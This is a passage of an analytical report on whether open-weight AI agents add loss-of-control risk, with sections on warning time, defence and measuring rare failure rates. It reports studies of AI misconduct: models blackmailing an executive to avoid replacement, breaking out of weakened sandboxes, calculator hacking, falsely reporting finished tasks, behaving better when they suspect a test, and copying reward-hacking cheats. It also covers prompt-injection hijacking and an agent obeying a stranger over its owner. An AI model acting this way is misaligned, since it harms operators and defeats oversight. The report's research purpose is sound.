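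Marginal-risk analysis has a general problem because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new open model raised total risk by 5%, no single comparison would look alarming, but after twenty releases the risk would be more than two and a half times as high. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Wallace and colleagues raise the same concern about their own method and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as added risk.

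That concession matters for agent failures because twenty developers could each truthfully say that their own release added little risk, and the total risk could still be unacceptable.

### The missing evidence on loss of control

The strongest current statement against the accumulation argument is in Tse and colleagues' 2026 framework, which leaves loss of control off its list for lack of "substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse. This goes further than Kapoor and colleagues, who simply set takeover aside, because Tse and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of loss of control before excluding it.

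*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also divides the subject this way. It discusses open weights mainly as a problem of misuse and puts loss of control in a separate section, on developers that use AI to automate their own safety work. There is a good reason for this: the leading companies have the most capable systems and run the most ambitious experiments with automation, so they are a natural place to look for loss of control.

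Other parts of the framework by Tse and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the exclusion. They keep "red lines" for loss of control, so a developer should hold back a model that crosses one. That is consistent, since a model can be too dangerous to publish even if a closed version would be just as dangerous. But they classify the ability to trick the systems that monitor a model after release as an accident risk, listing it among the flaws that can spread from one popular open model to many applications. An agent with that flaw is well on the way to escaping control, and nobody can repair every downloaded copy.

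Researchers also disagree about whether openness makes such shared flaws more or less harmful. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that open models may reduce correlated failures, because people customise them and the resulting applications behave differently. NTIA accepts that this can happen but points out that one very popular open model could also make applications behave alike, and neither source offers measurements.

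A lack of evidence counts for less when the evidence would be hard to find. Tse and colleagues themselves write that methods for monitoring the use of downloaded weights are still underdeveloped. Casper and colleagues write that the thousands of open models are hard to evaluate at scale, partly because testing how models behave after modification takes so much computing. If an agent misbehaves on the shop's own server, the shop may never tell anybody. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues that, for misuse, the absence of widespread catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety.

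Operators already run open-weight agents in large numbers, and a disaster would probably have made the news, so the lack of such reports is some evidence that disasters are rare with current models. It is weak evidence about smaller failures, which often go unreported, and about more capable future models.

The decision then depends largely on who has to produce the evidence. NTIA thinks restrictions should require significant evidence of risk, because they would burden research and competition. Someone more concerned that a release cannot be recalled will want evidence of safety before release. Both positions are reasonable, and the marginal-risk method gives no way to choose between them.

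### The reply that closed agents fail too

Tse and colleagues do not explain the exclusion at length, but people who agree with them can defend it with the same arithmetic the accumulation argument uses. Closed agents also run in enormous numbers and fail, as the incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed. If rare failures become near-certain over millions of runs, they will happen somewhere even if nobody ever publishes another set of weights. The baseline chance of a failure is then already close to 100%, and an open release cannot add much to it.

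Suppose again that one run in a million fails, and that operators run closed agents 10 million times, so the expected number of failures is ten. A developer then publishes an open model, and operators run it 5 million times. Some of these runs replace runs of closed agents. Others would not have happened without the open model, perhaps because the operator could not afford a closed one or could not send private data to a provider.

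| Situation | Closed runs | Open runs | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 10 million | 0 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| All open runs replace closed runs; same failure rate | 5 million | 5 million | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 4 million replace closed runs, 1 million are new; same failure rate | 6 million | 5 million | 11 | over 99.99% |
| 4 million replace closed runs, 1 million are new; open runs fail twice as often | 6 million | 5 million | 16 | over 99.99% |

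The chance of at least one failure is practically the same in every row, so the reply succeeds against the simplest version of the accumulation argument. If a failure will almost certainly happen somewhere even without a particular model, that is no reason to keep the model closed.

The expected number of failures does change, from ten to as many as sixteen, depending on how many runs are new and whether open agents fail more often, which they might if operators fine-tune them carelessly or no provider monitors them. The table also assumes that closed agents keep failing at the same rate. If a provider notices the flaw after three failures and corrects its model for every customer, the baseline may be nearer three than ten, and downloaded copies that nobody updates will account for a larger share of the failures. The reply gives no estimate of the number of new runs, the failure rate of open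 agents or the baseline.

The argument is also weakest for the harms that worry people most. At the earlier rate of one catastrophe in 10 billion runs, 10 million closed runs carry a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, the release raises that to 0.16%. The absolute increase is small, but a catastrophe was far from certain without the release, so the release can still raise the chance by about 60%. If closed agents did make a catastrophe almost certain, an open release would add little to the chance, but the urgent task would then be to control the closed agents.

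## The argument that warning time and defence will be enough

Many people who study AI control prioritise closed agents. They expect serious trouble to appear in the strongest closed models months before any open model can cause it, and they expect the world to use that time. A related view, popular among technology companies, is that open models make the world safer because defenders can use them too. People on both sides of the debate over open models accept that nobody can recall published weights.

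### Trouble in the laboratories first

In August 2024 Dickson spent a week at the Constellation Research Center, asking AI control researchers whether open models worried them. According to *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, the most common answer was that the best models inside the companies would stay far enough ahead that any loss of control would show up there first, and that this gap would give everyone time to respond. Dickson takes responding to mean that developers would stop publishing weights, or that governments would make them stop, before an open model became capable of the same thing.

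Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, relies on the same gap in an essay from August 2026. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones and expects that lead to last. He argues that if the companies can align their own models, they will have six months to warn people and plan a defence, and the defenders will keep the advantage afterwards. The condition matters because Alexander also thinks that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

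A commenter on Dickson's post, who studies how developers can control their models, makes a related argument that doesn't require every developer to be careful. If some developers, preferably the most powerful ones, have well-controlled models, those models can fight off attacks from uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources. Another commenter observes that publishing weights gives a weak group the model but not the computing power to run it at scale. A rogue agent on one rented server would face companies with whole data centres. That is a good reason to expect the defenders to win a long struggle, but it offers less protection against harms that take hardly any computing power, such as deleting a shop's backups.

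The most confident version of this argument comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 forecast and whom Dickson quotes in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026). Kokotajlo guesses that a minor laboratory might publish the equivalent of an early-2027 model in 2028. By then, he thinks, an "army of superintelligences" would probably catch any terrorists who tried to use it, and would know how to limit the damage if they succeeded. Dickson replies that this would require surveillance of open-model users worldwide within about two years, which no single country could impose and few AI leaders will defend in public.

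Alexander's second reason for calm is political. He writes that people hate paying to prevent disasters but love reacting to them. He predicts that criminals will use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, and that governments will then panic and ban the models. Even with bioterrorism, he expects a small disaster before a large one, because AI should make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He acknowledges that bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving quickly, so there may be no attempted attack between those two points.

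This reasoning works fairly well for ordinary agent failures. If agents can wreck a company by accident, other agents will probably have wrecked something smaller first. But Alexander makes an exception for a superintelligent system that plans a takeover, since it would hide its intentions until it was ready to act. He can't count on a small disaster to warn people of that danger, so his calm about open models depends entirely on closed models staying ahead.

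### The size of the lead

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score and calculates how long ago a closed model first matched the score of today's best open model. *Open-weight models* collects the group's results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does a similar calculation with scores from Artificial Analysis.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can hack, a skill an agent would often need to get out of a restricted system. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and on attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open model tested, matched closed models from four months earlier. On the 32-step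 attack, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier.

| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lead of closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

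Alexander's figure of six months is therefore about right for hacking but generous for general ability. Raschka's estimate of the general gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was also about three months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking for models from most of 2025. Artificial Analysis, in a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, put the general lag since mid-2023 at roughly three to nine months.

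According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed models. Part of the difference may be that finding a flaw is a smaller task than carrying out a long attack.

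All the figures in the table give the age of the closed models that open models have now matched, but someone preparing for trouble wants to know how long open models will take to match today's closed ones. The two can differ if closed models have just made a big jump. AISI reports such a jump in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its figures do not predict when open models will repeat it. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still placed Moonshot's new model well below the best closed ones. TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 on average in one simulated attack, against 28.5 for the leading American models. But GLM-5.2, released only a month before, had reached step 11.

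A lead in ability also doesn't guarantee that a closed model will be the first to show a rare failure. Suppose closed agents of a certain strength run 10 million times before an equally strong open model appears. If the failure happens once in a million runs, the companies should expect ten cases and will almost certainly have their warning. If it happens once in 100 million runs, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing even one. If operators then run the open model 300 million times over the following years, the chance of at least one failure is 95%. Developers can improve their chance of seeing a failure early by testing their models in situations likely to cause trouble, but the warning is still least dependable for the rare failures that the accumulation argument is about.

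Some failures may also be unique to open models, because a flaw that a customer introduces by fine-tuning downloaded weights will never appear in the laboratory's own tests.

### Whether anyone would act on a warning

In 2025 Dickson gave four reasons to doubt that a warning would stop dangerous models from reaching the public. Nearly two years of evidence on those reasons is now available.

Dickson expected the laboratories to keep quiet because they had become more secretive and more interested in profit. Even Anthropic, which had made the strongest promises, had committed only to publishing summaries about models it had already deployed. Dickson looks too pessimistic here. When OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the press reported it the same month. AISI disclosed the misconduct of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol that summer. At the end of July, 1,324 employees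 of leading AI companies publicly asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Still, the break-in and the misconduct AISI disclosed both involved people outside the companies, who could have spoken up anyway. An incident confined to a laboratory's own servers would be much easier to hide.

A disclosure also has to persuade people, and Dickson pointed out that nobody had agreed on what would count as a serious sign of danger. Researchers argued over early experiments in which models schemed or tampered with their own rewards, and senior politicians hardly noticed them. Dickson quoted the control researcher Buck Shlegeris, who doubted that evidence of misalignment would get developers to slow down when experts could not even agree on what a Californian AI bill said.

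Events in the summer of 2026 support this. Agents attacked real organisations, and the leading Chinese developers kept publishing weights. These incidents may have been too small to justify stopping, but nobody had decided beforehand how large an incident would have to be. Tse and colleagues have since proposed red lines that could help, but developers are free to ignore them. Anthropic supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

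Dickson's third reason was that some developers would publish no matter what the others did, and that one such developer is enough. Kimi K3 fits this closely. The British and American testers found that its safeguards did not block hacking, and according to Forkast (2026), Moonshot had scheduled the weights for release four days later. Moonshot has since published the stronger K3.1 Pro. Meta, Dickson's main example of a company devoted to open release, offered its Muse Spark model in April 2026 only through its own service, according to Epoch AI's data. That did little to reduce the supply of strong open models, since Chinese companies were already publishing them.

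One good counterexample is Z.AI, which held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work, as Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The company announced the model in mid-August, and by mid-October Epoch AI was ranking it as the best open-weight model at hacking. So at least one important developer will delay a release for safety, though this delay lasted about two months at most.

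Dickson's last reason was that policymakers had not committed themselves to restricting open models that show dangerous abilities. Industry had massively opposed even the modest provisions on open models in the Californian bill that Shlegeris mentioned. Dickson also argues that the rules would have to cover the whole world, because a company in a country with strict rules could use open models through a subsidiary elsewhere. Even if every country adopted the rules, someone might leak the weights of a closed model, as someone did in 2023 within a week of Meta sharing a Llama model with selected researchers. Enforcement would then mean policing who possesses a file, which decades of laws against pirated films suggest is hard. Dickson does not favour such rules today, and fears that only severe penalties and intense surveillance would make them work.

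Nothing since then has made global rules look closer. Most of the strongest open models come from China, so an American ban would not reach their developers. The White House has a voluntary framework for checking certain closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that it leaves out open models. An earlier Epoch AI study, which Dickson quotes, estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about a year and said that anything less was a short time for passing legislation. Epoch's current estimate is four months. Alexander may still be right that a disaster would make governments act faster, but he describes how one frightened government would respond, and several would have to act together.

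### Copies already in circulation

If the warning came in time and every developer in the world stopped publishing open models that day, those already in circulation would be some months behind the closed model that triggered the warning. If the danger depends on ability, they should be too weak to cause it, unless they later become more capable.

Published models may not stay weak. One of Dickson's commenters cites Llama 3 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, before people knew how to train such a model to work through problems in long chains of reasoning. By February 2025 anyone could do this very cheaply by fine-tuning it on about a thousand worked examples. The commenter concludes that a published model should be treated as having every ability that later methods might draw out of it.

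GLM-5.3 is newer and stronger evidence. Z.AI's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text. The two models share the same base. GLM-5.2 was already public in June, so while Z.AI was holding back the weights of GLM-5.3, other people already had much of what the new model was built from. Few of them had Z.AI's expertise or computing power, but Alexander's reassurance that people with open weights can use a model but cannot improve it now looks too strong.

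Some failures don't require a more capable model. An agent running on current open weights could already delete the online shop's backups. A warning about this kind of failure would have to reach the engineer, who could then take away the agent's permission to delete files. Providers could stop offering a model with a bad record, and software makers could fix the weaknesses that agents exploit. AISI describes the lead of closed models as preparation time for defenders. Defenders who use it that way benefit even if no government ever restricts a release, because their preparation also protects against copies that have already been released.

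### Open models as a defence

Technology companies argued for open models as a defence in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026. Microsoft's copy lists more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including NVIDIA, Google and OpenAI. The signatories concede that modified versions of a published model are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that openness lets many teams look for flaws in the models, while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and those models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

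The signatories have commercial reasons to believe this. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that NVIDIA benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. Anthropic, which did not sign, earns its money from closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects that developers cannot revoke or update open weights, although the company says it "has never advocated for a ban".

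The best example supporting the signatories is Hugging Face's response to the July break-in. Closed commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs because the material looked dangerous, so the company used open models that it could run itself. The Next Web identifies one of them as GLM-5.2. A closed provider might solve this problem by relaxing its filters for vetted security teams. But during the attack Hugging Face needed a model that already worked, and no one else's policy could stop it from using GLM-5.2.

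Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Epoch AI found an example of that difference in speed in the Firefox browser. When Firefox's developers repair a security flaw, the repair can become public before users receive the update, and a skilled reader can work out the flaw from it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla could use the same model to check its code, but every user would still be exposed until the update arrived. Alexander's expectation that defenders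 will keep the advantage depends on shortening delays like this one.

All of this evidence concerns deliberate attacks. Some of the same defences work against agent failures, since a well-protected computer will resist a stranger's runaway agent as well as a criminal's. Defending against a failure of the shop's own agent is in some ways easier, because that agent is not usually working against the shop. The shop could also run a second open model on its own server to check each command, without sending customer records to anyone. But if both models have the same weights, they may share the flaw that caused the failure.

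Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the marginal-risk framework, make the general case for resilience in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and to cause accidents that society can manage in familiar ways. They argue that developers and the businesses that deploy AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, and that market pressure will often be enough to make them do it, with regulation filling the gaps. They prefer strengthening society's ability to absorb harm over keeping models scarce, partly because scarcity would leave everyone dependent on a few companies.

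This argument applies well to the shop, which loses money when its agent deletes the backups and so has good reason to keep a spare copy somewhere the agent can't reach. It applies less well when the damage falls on strangers, or when the operator is one of the few who don't care. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, a single reckless run accounted for about 99% of the expected failures, and market pressure works mainly on the other 999. The people a reckless operator's agent might harm have to protect themselves, though they did not choose the model and may not know it is running.

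## How often agents go wrong without being asked to

The damage that careless operators can do depends partly on how often their agents fail, and the accumulation argument depends on the same rate. But small failure rates are hard to measure. An engineer who has watched a coding agent make 200 repairs without trouble will probably trust it, yet an agent that fails in 1% of runs has a 13% chance of completing 200 without a failure.

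### What clean tests can rule out

If testers see no failures in *m* runs, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*m*. This is the rate at which *m* runs would produce no failures only 5% of the time. At a failure rate of *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^*m*, or roughly e^(−*mp*). That chance is 5% when *mp* equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3.

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the agent's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. The true rate may be far below these limits, or even zero.

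Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that they were at least that safe, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

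Agents are easier to test than cars in one respect, because testers can run many copies at once. At ten minutes a run, a thousand copies would finish 3 million runs in three weeks. Somebody would still have to build millions of realistic tasks and check what the agent did in each, beyond reading its closing message. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a live trial in which agents sometimes reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

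The bound also applies only to runs like the ones in the test. A thousand clean runs by an agent that can only read files are no evidence about how often an agent with the administrator's password goes wrong.

### Forecasting from near misses

A model that behaves well in a test may have come close to behaving badly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in testing. Their method has five steps:

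1. Collect between 100 and 1,000 test queries from the same source that real use will draw on.
2. Estimate each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can put the same query to the model many times and count. If the behaviour is one particular sentence, they can calculate the chance directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.
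3. Convert each probability *p* into the score −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises, and keep the ten highest scores.
4. Plot those scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and rare extremes, gives reasons to expect something close to a straight line.
5. Extend the line to find the score that one query in 100,000 would exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

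Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the riskiest one produces the behaviour 1% of the time, and the tenth riskiest 0.1% of the time. If the straight-line trend continues, the logarithm of the probability moves a third of the way to zero each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is then about 5% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, 13% for the riskiest of 100,000 and 26% for the riskiest of a million. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would very probably not have seen the behaviour.

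Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, first tested the method on misuse, with questions designed to draw out instructions for making dangerous substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed the scores follow a bell curve, was too low 72% of the time.

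Their second test is closer to agent failure because nobody in it asks for harm. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, for assistants with different jobs and personalities. The model being tested then answered questions with two options, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding being switched off or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the simpler method. On questions where no test prompt had made the bad option the likelier one, the average error was 14 points. Forecasts of how often a system prompt would lead the model to a bad choice were typically wrong by a factor of about eleven, against more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

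That would be accurate enough to tell a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options differs from acting on a real server, and they never forecast more than about a thousandfold beyond their test sets.

The method assumes that test queries are like real queries. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from earlier use or a small trial release. The provider of a closed model can do that and update its forecast as customers' use changes. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what most operators do with it, so its tests may miss the set-up that matters most.

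*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows mathematically that the forecast can be far too low when real use contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. In practice, when Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. A better formula may not help, because a model's behaviour on common inputs can carry little information about its behaviour on rare ones. They therefore fine-tune the model until its worst failures fall on the line. In their two main experiments, this divided the squared forecast error by 14 and by about 60. Developers could do this before publishing weights, but an operator who fine-tuned a downloaded copy might change the pattern again.

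Other researchers have found a way to estimate the risk of a single query from fewer answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which misbehaves often, and then correct for how much less likely the real model is to give each answer. With 500 answers they can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 answers from the real model with no misbehavior would only show that the probability is below about 0.6%. Their method still needs someone to choose the queries, and the choice matters a great deal. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how likely prompts are to make each of ten open-weight and two frontier models use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially across models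 and sets of prompts.

The most direct way to get realistic queries is to replay real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. Automated graders counted the bad replies to forecast how often they would occur, and after release the researchers compared the forecasts with the actual rates. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had looked something up. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real computing environments.

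Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. The best data also belong to the companies that run the models. When the researchers used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead, their average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The estimates are still useful for chat, but the researchers did not test whether a public collection would work for agents. Agents are harder to replay because the simulation has to reproduce the files and services they act on.

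### Rates that researchers have measured

Published failure rates for current models range from almost every run to less than one output in 10,000, mostly because the tests are very different. The table combines Anthropic's sandbox tests, as reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026); Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model; the ChatGPT figure from Williams and colleagues; and Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*.

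| Model | Weights | Unwanted behaviour | Conditions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | Blackmailed an executive | Fictional company about to replace the model | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Blackmailed an executive | Same | 79% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | Used passwords, other credentials or files from outside its sandbox | Deliberately weakened sandbox | 39% of scenarios |
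| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | Same | Same | 3.3% of scenarios |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Closed | Same | Same | 3.1% of scenarios |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | Calculator hacking | Real ChatGPT conversations | 0.035% of replies |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Unwanted shortcuts, some with checks disabled | Monitored outputs | Under 0.01% of outputs |

In the blackmail test, an agent with access to a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left the agent few other options, so the percentages show what models can do under pressure, not how often they fail in ordinary use. They do show that a closed model can behave as badly as an open one in the same situation.

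The sandbox tests are more like everyday work. A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to keep an agent away from everything it does not need, and Anthropic weakened it to see whether its models would take advantage. The online shop's agent faces the same choice when it finds the administrator's password in a log. Estimating a failure rate from these tests requires knowing how often agents get such an opportunity in ordinary runs. If they got one in every thousand runs, Mythos 5 would fail about 39 times in 100,000 runs and Mythos 5.2 about 3 times. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos 5, some operators would probably keep using it, with its higher failure rate.

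Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it had written that the situation seemed real, and 6.5% of the time when it had written that it was probably a test. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often wrote that it suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes its real behaviour harder to predict. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of records from every type of conventional test as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. A low failure rate in an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use than it looks.

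The lowest rate in the table comes from monitoring rather than staged scenarios. The unwanted actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found no overtly malicious ones. But an agent produces many outputs in one run. If a 40-step run contains 40 outputs, a rate of 0.01% per output becomes about 0.4% per run, or about 4,000 failures in a million runs. Most of them would presumably be minor.

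Evidence on open-weight agents is thinner. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with their own computers, email accounts and almost unlimited permissions. Four used the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and two used the closed Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers worked with the agents and tried to break them. One Kimi agent had promised someone other than its owner to keep a secret. When this person pressed it to delete an email containing the secret, the agent had no tool for doing so, so it asked this person, rather than its owner, for confirmation and then reset its owner's entire local email set-up. Shapira and colleagues document eleven cases and say they were not estimating rates. They also found that the agents rarely acted on their own initiative and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, which is somewhat reassuring about agents left running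 unattended.

Outsiders can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads while doing its job. In a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed malicious instructions about twelve times as often as agents built on leading American models. The open-weight GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant than the other Chinese open models that CAISI tested, so open weights alone don't explain the weakness. Hijacking differs from the shop agent's mistake because somebody outside the shop wants the harm, but it is still part of the risk to operators who never asked for anything dangerous.

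### What harmless fine-tuning does

A 2023 experiment measured the accidental weakening of safety training that Tse and colleagues warn about. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that it answered in a fully harmful way rose from 0.3% to 16%. The share also rose for GPT-3.5, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, from 5.5% to about 32%. Closed models therefore carry this risk too, although their providers can test customers' versions or stop offering the service.

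Qi's experiment measured how often a model obeys a harmful request, so it is direct evidence about misuse. A customer who fine-tunes a model on old emails and never asks it for anything dangerous might see no change. But other experiments suggest that narrow training can alter behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and some of the models then gave hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Those training data were not harmless, but a company could produce something similar by accident if it trained a model on years of its own badly secured code. Neither experiment tested whether typical business fine-tuning makes agents delete more files or ignore more permissions.

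Testing every variant would be very expensive. Showing that a model fails in fewer than one run in a thousand takes 3,000 runs without a failure, so testing all 170,000 or more Qwen variants to that standard would take over 500 million runs. Testers would have to concentrate on the few variants that many people use as agents.

### Failures that spread between agents

It is easiest to calculate how rare failures add up when runs do not affect one another, but operators increasingly run agents in teams that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study whether agents in such teams copy one another's cheating.

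Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to write code to get around the tests, and to stop and report the problem if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer for that one input. The equivalent in the shop would be a repair that passes every check but gets the daily totals wrong.

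Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared file that listed each member's code from the previous round and marked it as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. A failure rate measured on agents working alone can therefore be more than ten times too low for agents in a team.

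The cheating rate also rose without teamwork. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. An operator could easily include that statement in instructions without seeing any danger in it.

Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When one cheater's code appeared without a label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings to 2. Once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, most agents cheated despite a warning.

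Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But when agents continued in a single conversation, 70% cheated on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one.

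These were programming problems with a built-in trap, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often an outbreak would start in ordinary work. The two small open-weight models Vaid tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. The closed Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's cheat. In this experiment, the difference between two closed models was much larger than any difference openness could explain.

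This kind of copying will mostly stay within one operator's team, since agents at the shop and at a bank don't normally read the same record. But one cheat accepted into shared material, such as public code, could reach many operators' agents at once.

### Whether open models fail more often

Researchers have not shown that agents fail more often because their weights are public. Given the same instructions and tools, a model would behave the same way on its developer's computers as on a shop's. DeepSeek's weakness against hijacking could reflect how much effort its developer put into safety training, and closed models also differ greatly from one another.

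In actual use, though, open-weight agents probably fail more often than closed ones. Operators keep old versions that a closed provider would have withdrawn, they fine-tune without testing, and no provider is watching for patterns across customers. Each of these could raise the failure rate, but nobody knows by how much. Other factors may lower it, for instance if companies that run their own models are more technically skilled than the average customer of a closed one.

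One experiment could show whether open models themselves fail more often than closed ones. Testers would give open and closed models of similar ability the same tools, permissions and tasks, then inspect the state of the computers instead of relying on the agents' reports. They would repeat the tests with the most popular fine-tuned variants and with careless set-ups, and would include teams of agents as well as single agents. If the closed model failed in 1% of runs, about 2,300 runs of each model would usually be enough to detect a failure rate twice as high in the open one. If it failed once in 100,000 runs, the testers would need more than 2 million runs of each, so they would have to rely on forecasts from near misses.

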